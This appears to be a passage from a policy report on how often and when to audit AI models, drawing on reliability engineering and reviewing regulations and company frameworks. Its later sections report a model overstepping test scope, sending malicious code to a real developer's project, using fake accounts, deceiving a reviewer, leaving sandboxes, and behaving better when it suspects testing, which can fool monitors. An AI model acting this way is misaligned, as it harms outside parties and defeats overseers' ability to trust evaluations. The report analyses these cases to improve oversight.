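| 1% | 0.8 | 125 | 144 | 30 | 298 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 62 | 81 | 60 | 203 |
| 3% | 2.4 | 41 | 60 | 90 | 191 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 31 | 49 | 120 | 200 |
| 8% | 6.5 | 15 | 33 | 241 | 288 |

A threshold of 3% is the cheapest of the five, but 2% and 4% cost only about 5% more, so the developer doesn't need precise figures. At 1%, false alarms cost about as much as the audits, because each audit of a sound model has a 5% chance of causing a needless $2 million rollback. If an undetected defect did ten times as much harm, 1% would be the cheapest.

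*When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulations of drug factories. It compared inspection rules that account for the cost of a manufacturing failure with a fixed rule that ignores it. When failures cost little, the fixed rule caught more of them but gave a worse overall result, because it required more frequent inspections than the failures justified. As the cost rose, the cost-based rules required earlier inspections and caught more failures than the fixed rule, and their advantage grew faster than the cost.

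### Adaptive plans

Under a threshold rule, results change only the date of the next audit. An ideal plan would base every action on everything learned so far. This is a sequential decision problem, which engineers draw as a tree. Each branch is one possible history of decisions, inspection results and damage, with its own probability and total cost.

The decision tree grows too quickly to search. Bismut and Straub allow three actions for each part at each step (leave it alone, inspect it, or inspect and repair it) and three possible observations (no inspection, nothing found, or damage found). A complete plan must specify an action for every possible history, so by their formula one part has about 1.6 million possible plans over three steps and about 12 billion billion over four.

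Bismut and Straub therefore consider only plans that follow a simple rule with a few adjustable numbers, which they call a heuristic. Theirs has four:

- the number of years between inspection campaigns
- a failure probability that triggers an extra campaign
- the number of welds to inspect in each campaign
- a weight that helps decide which welds come first

The ranking multiplies each weld's probability of failure by its importance, which is how much the structure's probability of failure would rise if that weld alone failed. The weight sets how much this importance counts. A computer tries random values for the four numbers, simulates the structure's life under each set, and concentrates later trials around the cheapest sets.

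Bismut and Straub tested the method on a computer model of a steel frame for an offshore wind turbine, with 22 critical welds and a 40-year life. Each inspection campaign cost 1 unit plus 0.1 per weld inspected, a repair cost 0.3, and a collapse cost 3,000. After about 1,600 simulated lifetimes, the best plan was to inspect nine welds every seven years. Its expected cost was 20.1, of which 13.0 came from the risk of collapse, 6.3 from inspections and 0.8 from repairs. The exact values of the trigger and the weight made little difference.

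In the simulation, the first campaign found no damage in nine welds. Bismut and Straub then optimised the rule again, which lengthened the inspection interval from seven years to nine and kept the number of welds at nine. The expected cost of the remaining years fell from 16.9 to 15.9, or about 6%, which is close to the 5% standard error they gave for the first plan's estimated cost. They attribute the small gain to the unsurprising inspection result, and expect bigger changes after unexpected ones. On average, revising a plan can never make it worse, because keeping the old plan is always an option, but this guarantee holds only if the model of deterioration is right.

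Bismut and Straub report that, for a single part, earlier studies found regular intervals or a fixed threshold did about as well as far more elaborate methods. An AI developer can therefore start with a simple rule and revise it when an audit finds something unexpected. For example, if the developer's belief about the rate of new defects is Gamma(1, 100), the mean is 1% a month. Three more months without a new defect lower the mean only to 0.97%. One new defect in that time raises it to 1.9%, which cuts the interval between clean audits from 3.2 months to about 1.6.

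*A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) gives a formula for adjusting the interval by hand. It starts from a maximum interval T, multiplies it by a constant k once for every known area of damage, and shortens it further as the worst damage approaches the level that counts as failure. It also sets a minimum interval to leave time to prepare. A developer could apply this formula to a model's open weaknesses. With T = 6 months, k = 0.8, three open weaknesses and the worst one halfway to an unacceptable level, the next audit would be due after 6 × 0.8³ × 0.5, or about 1.5 months. The formula is easy to follow, but the developer would have to choose k and define "halfway".

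### Auditing several products at once

In the wind turbine example, inspecting nine welds in one campaign costs 1.9, while nine separate trips would cost 9.9. Straub and Faber explain that getting to the welds and interrupting the structure's operation often account for most of the expense, so inspecting welds that are not due for another year on the same trip can save money. AI audits also have fixed costs, such as agreeing on access, setting up a secure environment and learning how the system works. If these total $80,000 and each product adds $10,000, auditing five products built on one model costs $130,000 together and $450,000 separately.

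The auditors may not need to examine every product that shares a model, because the model's weaknesses can appear in all of them. Suppose the shared model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, which would have a 50% chance of affecting each product. Each product also has a 1% chance of its own defect, for instance in its permission checks. An audit detects 80% of defects and never raises a false alarm.

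| Products audited, all clean | Chance of a defect in a product nobody audited |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% |

The first three audits provide most of the information about the shared model. After about ten, we learn almost nothing from another audit except the condition of the product it examines. Straub and Faber found the same pattern for welds. They suggest inspecting fewer welds in the first campaign, starting with the least reliable, and postponing the rest if the results are better than expected. For AI, the least reliable welds probably correspond to the products with the widest permissions and the fewest safeguards.

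Sampling can miss isolated failures. For structures with many backup parts, such as ships, Straub and Faber recommend cheap visual checks over large areas instead of precise inspections of a few places. Similarly, an AI developer could run a short automated test on every product each week and save full audits for a sample. Straub and Faber also propose deliberately weak welds that give early warning. A developer could adapt this idea by keeping an internal copy of the model with fewer safeguards and giving it the same harmless tasks every day. If that copy starts failing, the deployed copies need attention.

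*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes sampling for a different purpose, to check whether researchers understand work that AI has done for them. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work that depends on it would stop until they could. The paper argues that a sample is enough to detect a general loss of understanding without slowing everyone down.

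### Events or the calendar

Developers introduce many new defects when they change a model, so a fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when to check for them. If a developer updates the model every three months and audits it just before each update, it examines a version that customers are about to stop using, and a defect in the new version can go unnoticed for three months. An audit just after each update takes no more work and finds the defect at the start of those three months.

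Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend basing the schedule on how quickly the thing being audited changes. They suggest annual or half-yearly audits for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and continuous automated checks of the model's behaviour and settings. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse when those conditions change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

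The threshold method offers one answer, which is to estimate how much risk each change adds. Just after a clean audit, the chance of a defect in the earlier example is 0.9%:

- An update with a 5% chance of introducing a serious defect raises it to 5.8%, so an audit is due at once. A new tool could easily add as much.
- A minor patch with a 1% chance of doing so raises it to 1.9%. The patch needs no audit of its own, but it brings the next one forward by a month.
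- If use of the model doubles, so does the potential loss, and the rollback threshold falls from 4% to 2%. The next audit is then due after 1.1 months instead of 3.2.

Changes in how people use a model can matter even when the number of users stays the same. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users adapt to a system's outputs and find unintended uses for it, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. A large shift in how people use a model should therefore trigger a re-examination.

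Audits triggered by an event work only if somebody notices the event, and a company that rents its model from a supplier may not. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models act as venture investors and judge the same business pitch while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Of four models audited in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Its name was unchanged, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. In a repeat test five weeks later, the figure was 0.38. Over the same five weeks, the preference of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, also under an unchanged name. Facchini repeated each test only once, so some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

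Facchini recommends auditing a deployed model again when it changes, rather than at fixed intervals, and identifying in every response the version that produced it. Suppliers' announcements are not enough to track these changes. Facchini found that suppliers promise between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a model, and that in both cases where a promise could be checked, the supplier gave three months instead of six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in its changelog, but the change wasn't visible in the model's responses.

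Event-based audits seem right for developers, who know when they change a model. Their customers also need scheduled audits, at least until suppliers identify versions reliably. A customer can run a small, fixed set of tests every day and audit the model when the results clearly shift. Scheduled audits suit dangers that don't begin with a clear event, such as new attacks and slowly declining standards among staff. A fixed schedule also prevents a developer from avoiding an audit by calling a major update minor.

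### Unannounced audits

People who know when an inspection is coming can prepare for it. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) measured this in a field experiment on illegal sales of hake, a fish. The frequency and predictability of inspections varied across markets, while mystery shoppers recorded what the vendors did. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. They had mainly learned from the frequent, regular visits when to hide it.

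A developer could similarly switch off a risky feature or tighten a filter for the week of an audit. One remedy is to make the gaps between audits random. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) plans inspections so that the gaps roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means the chance of an inspection on any given day doesn't depend on when the last one was. But some gaps will be long. If the average gap is 3.2 months, about one in seven will exceed 6.4 months, by which time the chance of a defect in the earlier example would have reached 7%. Setting a maximum gap prevents this, but the audit becomes predictable again as the limit approaches. It may be better to keep the scheduled audits and add a few random ones.

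Outsiders can run simple surprise audits through ordinary customer accounts. Facchini made 248,400 requests through publicly available paid access. Deeper audits need the developer's cooperation, so the developer will know the date, but the auditors can keep their choice of products, logs and tests secret until they arrive. Brundage and colleagues also want secure test environments where the developer can't watch the tests, so that it can't train the model to pass them.

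Surprise audits do less to stop the model itself from adapting, because models usually detect tests from their content rather than their timing. To catch this adaptation, auditors also have to make their requests look like ordinary use.

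## What do AI developers and regulators require today?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some AI developers to report serious incidents, and the European rules also require monitoring after release. The largest developers have their own safety frameworks, which state when they will reassess a model. Neither the laws nor the frameworks set a failure rate at which a developer must withdraw a model.

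### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a monitoring plan and to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national authority. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

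In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that fills in the details of Article 55. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under Measure 3.5, signatories gather information after release to check whether a model's risks are still acceptable. The code suggests sources such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults and public forums, and it asks signatories to give independent evaluators access to the model.

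| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | When the developer must reassess |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Continuously, under its monitoring plan |
| Code of Practice, systemic-risk models | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | At least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and after events that undermine the last assessment |
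| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yearly for its safety framework; before releasing a new or substantially modified model |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Yearly for its safety framework |

These deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer whose monitoring misses half of all failures never has to report that half. Only a duty to monitor can correct this, and SB 53 has no detailed equivalent of the one in Article 72.

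The code has the most specific rules on reassessment. A developer that has signed it must update its risk report on a model when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons include new tools, a large change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. If the developer plans to make the change, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version. This is close to the earlier argument for auditing a model when it changes, but the developer decides whether a change is large enough to require an update.

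Not all of these rules apply yet. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

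Only the EU rules include a clear power to order a withdrawal. National authorities can make a provider withdraw or recall a high-risk system that presents a risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its transparency and reporting rules, but it gives no official the power to take a model off the market. New York's law also relies mainly on fines.

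The reports will not form a public record of failures. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The two American laws apply to only a few developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. Outside assessors therefore still have to estimate failure rates from news stories and whatever companies choose to release.

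### What the companies promise

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026 version), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Company | Scheduled reassessment | Events that lead to reassessment | Failure rate or probability that triggers restriction or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model | None |
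| OpenAI | No fixed interval for a deployed model | A new frontier model, an unexpected jump in capability, or a major change in deployment, such as releasing the weights | None |
| Google DeepMind | Regular testing, with no fixed interval | A new frontier model, or a version with meaningful new capabilities | None |

All three rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model could help someone do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, applies two such thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards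 it had used for the previous model.

A capability threshold defines when a developer should add safeguards, but not what the developer should do if those safeguards fail more often than expected. A developer could fully comply with its framework even if its model's failure rate doubled, as long as the model's abilities stayed the same and nobody judged the failures serious enough to reopen the assessment.

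Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic lists changes to its policy between its February and August 2026 risk reports, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, since early thresholds were often vague, but a company that can change its thresholds every few months loses part of the benefit of setting them in advance.

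Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, which let outsiders follow its reasoning over time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly publish their findings alongside each new model. All three companies and Meta took part in a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

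### An AI model attacks a stranger's software

The incident that most clearly changed a published assessment began in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

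In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by permitted means, so it submitted malicious code to a software project owned by a real developer with no connection to the test. It created fake accounts to press for approval, and when a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. With a flat prior, this gives a mean rate of 22% per run, with a 90% interval from about 13% to 33%. But AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. Some tasks were also faulty because their instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. A developer can't apply the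 22% rate to ordinary customers because it comes from hard hacking tasks under those conditions.

The incident matters more as evidence of a defect that may also appear in other long and difficult tasks. The laws above probably would not have required anyone to report it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, and the incident caused none. SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, but Mythos 5 deceived a stranger during a government test. Only the Code of Practice clearly covers such events, because it treats a near miss as a possible reason to update a model's risk report. AISI disclosed the incident anyway, on 4 August, about a week after it ended.

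### From "very low" to "low"

For almost a year, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from its deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". By April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as still very low, but higher than before. It raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report and repeated that rating in the September system card for Mythos 5.1.

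Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests, including AISI's incident and the cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic had found in its own transcripts. The company gave no probability in that explanation, either before or after the revision.

Anthropic also changed the rating before it had finished investigating. On 9 September it was still planning to assess AISI's transcripts, and it published the results on 23 October. An assessor who learns that a model has done something unexpected should raise the risk estimate at once and refine it later, because otherwise the old estimate stays in place until the investigation ends.

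More uncertainty can raise an estimate of risk even if the most likely explanation is still harmless. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 99% chance that a model is well understood and a 1% chance that it is badly misunderstood. If the chance of it causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 in the first case and 1 in 100 in the second, the overall risk is about 1.1 in 10,000. If an incident then raises the chance that the model is badly misunderstood to 5%, the overall risk rises to about 5.1 in 10,000, nearly five times as high, although the assessor still thinks the model is probably well understood. Anthropic may have reasoned this way, but without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether its estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

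In the same August report, Anthropic revised another finding after discovering a gap in its safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and the company downgraded its February verdict. The model had not changed, but the earlier assessment had wrongly assumed that the safeguard was running everywhere.

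### What AISI's experiments added

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI published two sets of simulated experiments. In one set, they recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary the model was working from. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

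In the other, they gave eight models 100 different hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

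The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. The low figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are also less reassuring than they look. These two models held back mainly because they met or expected practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier. The newer Claude models mostly gave the reason that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

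Järviniemi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt clean monitoring records. They note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier, similar incident, because the model claimed its targets were simulated, which made its actions look legitimate.

### How much of the improvement is real?

Mythos 5.1 attacked 200 times less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

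The earlier formula for detection probability shows how strong this effect would have to be. If awareness prevents a share *q* of the attacks that a model would otherwise make, then

underlying rate = observed rate / (1 − q)

Awareness of being tested would have to prevent 99.5% of attacks to explain the whole drop from 60% to 0.3%. If it prevented 90%, the underlying rate for Mythos 5.1 would be 3%, a twentieth of the old rate. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, unless the newer model recognises almost every test and holds back each time. AISI's caution is still reasonable, because nobody has measured *q*, and an underlying rate of 3% would be ten times the observed rate.

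A later result is easier to explain away. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and counted how often Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

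If awareness of being tested prevented 92% of violations, it would explain the whole drop. If it prevented 90%, the underlying rate would be 31%, not far below the old rate. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Monitoring real work where similar shortcuts are available would help distinguish between the two explanations.

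Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low", the same as in August, even though the rate of violations in the sandbox had fallen by a factor of more than twelve. The company may have thought that the greater awareness offset the better results, or that the improvement was real but too small to justify "very low". A rating with so few levels can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do the rules specify a method of analysis?

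As Mengesha and colleagues note, neither Article 72 nor Measure 3.5 specifies how to analyse monitoring data. Article 72 requires analysis without naming a method, and Measure 3.5 lists ways to gather information. The AI Act originally required the Commission to adopt a template for monitoring plans, but the November 2025 proposal would replace the template with guidance.

However, Measure 3.4 of the code does require signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitoring is supposed to inform that estimate. The estimate can be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers, so a developer could comply either by updating a gamma distribution every week or by holding a meeting and recording the risk as "moderate".

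It would be premature for regulators to prescribe one statistical model, because the right one depends on the kind of failure and on how the developer collects its data. Regulators could more easily require the inputs that every method needs. If incident reports also gave the amount of exposure, the estimated detection probability and the AI model's version, others could do their own calculations.

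### Has any developer published its residual risk?

The December 2025 essay from MIRI says that, to its author's knowledge, no major AI company has published "anything remotely resembling a concrete estimate" of residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. That claim was too sweeping if a judgement in words counts, because Anthropic's pilot report had already stated a conclusion about residual risk in October.

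The claim still holds for the documents discussed here if "concrete" means a number. The main claims in Anthropic's August report, for instance, are that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". None of the three companies' frameworks states an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

Individual employees have been more specific. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one employee's estimate from September 2026. That estimate is personal and about AI in general, so it can't substitute for a company's estimate for a particular model with its safeguards in place.

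### The case for words

The best argument against publishing a number is that nobody has the data to support one. As MIRI's essay acknowledges, a refinery engineer has decades of records and a detailed understanding of how equipment fails. AI companies mainly have test results, so a figure such as 1 in 40,000 would be based on guesses, and readers might trust it too much because it looks calculated.

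Stating confidence in words can also be more honest than giving a number when the main uncertainty is whether the argument is right. Anthropic's case depends heavily on the claim that its models probably can't hide misbehaviour from its checks. If that claim is false, most of the reassuring evidence loses its value. A written argument lets reviewers see and challenge this dependence, which a single probability would hide. Mengesha and colleagues defend their own verbal confidence ratings by noting that climate scientists and writers of clinical guidelines also use them when they can't quantify uncertainty precisely.

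Outside reviewers have found faults in a qualitative case. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low, and criticised the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of results. Such reviews have limits. For a later one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the company's review.

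### The case for numbers

People attach very different odds to the same words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the others what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The ambiguity grows when an argument combines several such judgements. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 70%, the chance of unmitigated harm is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Another reader takes them to mean 10% and 50%, and gets 5%. The second figure is almost 17 times the first, and only the second is above the 4% rollback threshold in the earlier example. Both readers could accept every sentence of the safety case and still disagree about whether to roll back the model.

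Other fields have set numerical limits on risk. According to MIRI's essay, a well-run American oil company routinely accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from one source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Anthropic describes its estimate as "low", which is too vague to compare with Compton's limit.

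The essay also describes a practical compromise in which a developer could publish a band, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year", together with the assumptions that could push the risk outside it. This would avoid false precision and still show how far an incident had moved the estimate. Reliability engineers who compare hundreds of risks often use a similar approximation, rounding each probability to the nearest power of ten. The United Nations' climate panel similarly gives its words fixed meanings, so "very unlikely" in its reports means a probability of at most 10%.

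A probability of catastrophe would still be hard to check, because a year without one is consistent with almost any small probability. But developers could build a track record by forecasting quantities that they can measure soon afterwards. Before testing Mythos 5.2, for example, Anthropic could have published a forecast of how often it would leave the weakened sandbox and how often its successor would do so in real use. OpenAI's deployment simulations already produce such forecasts for more ordinary failures. A company whose forecasts were usually close would earn some trust in its judgement about risks that nobody can measure.
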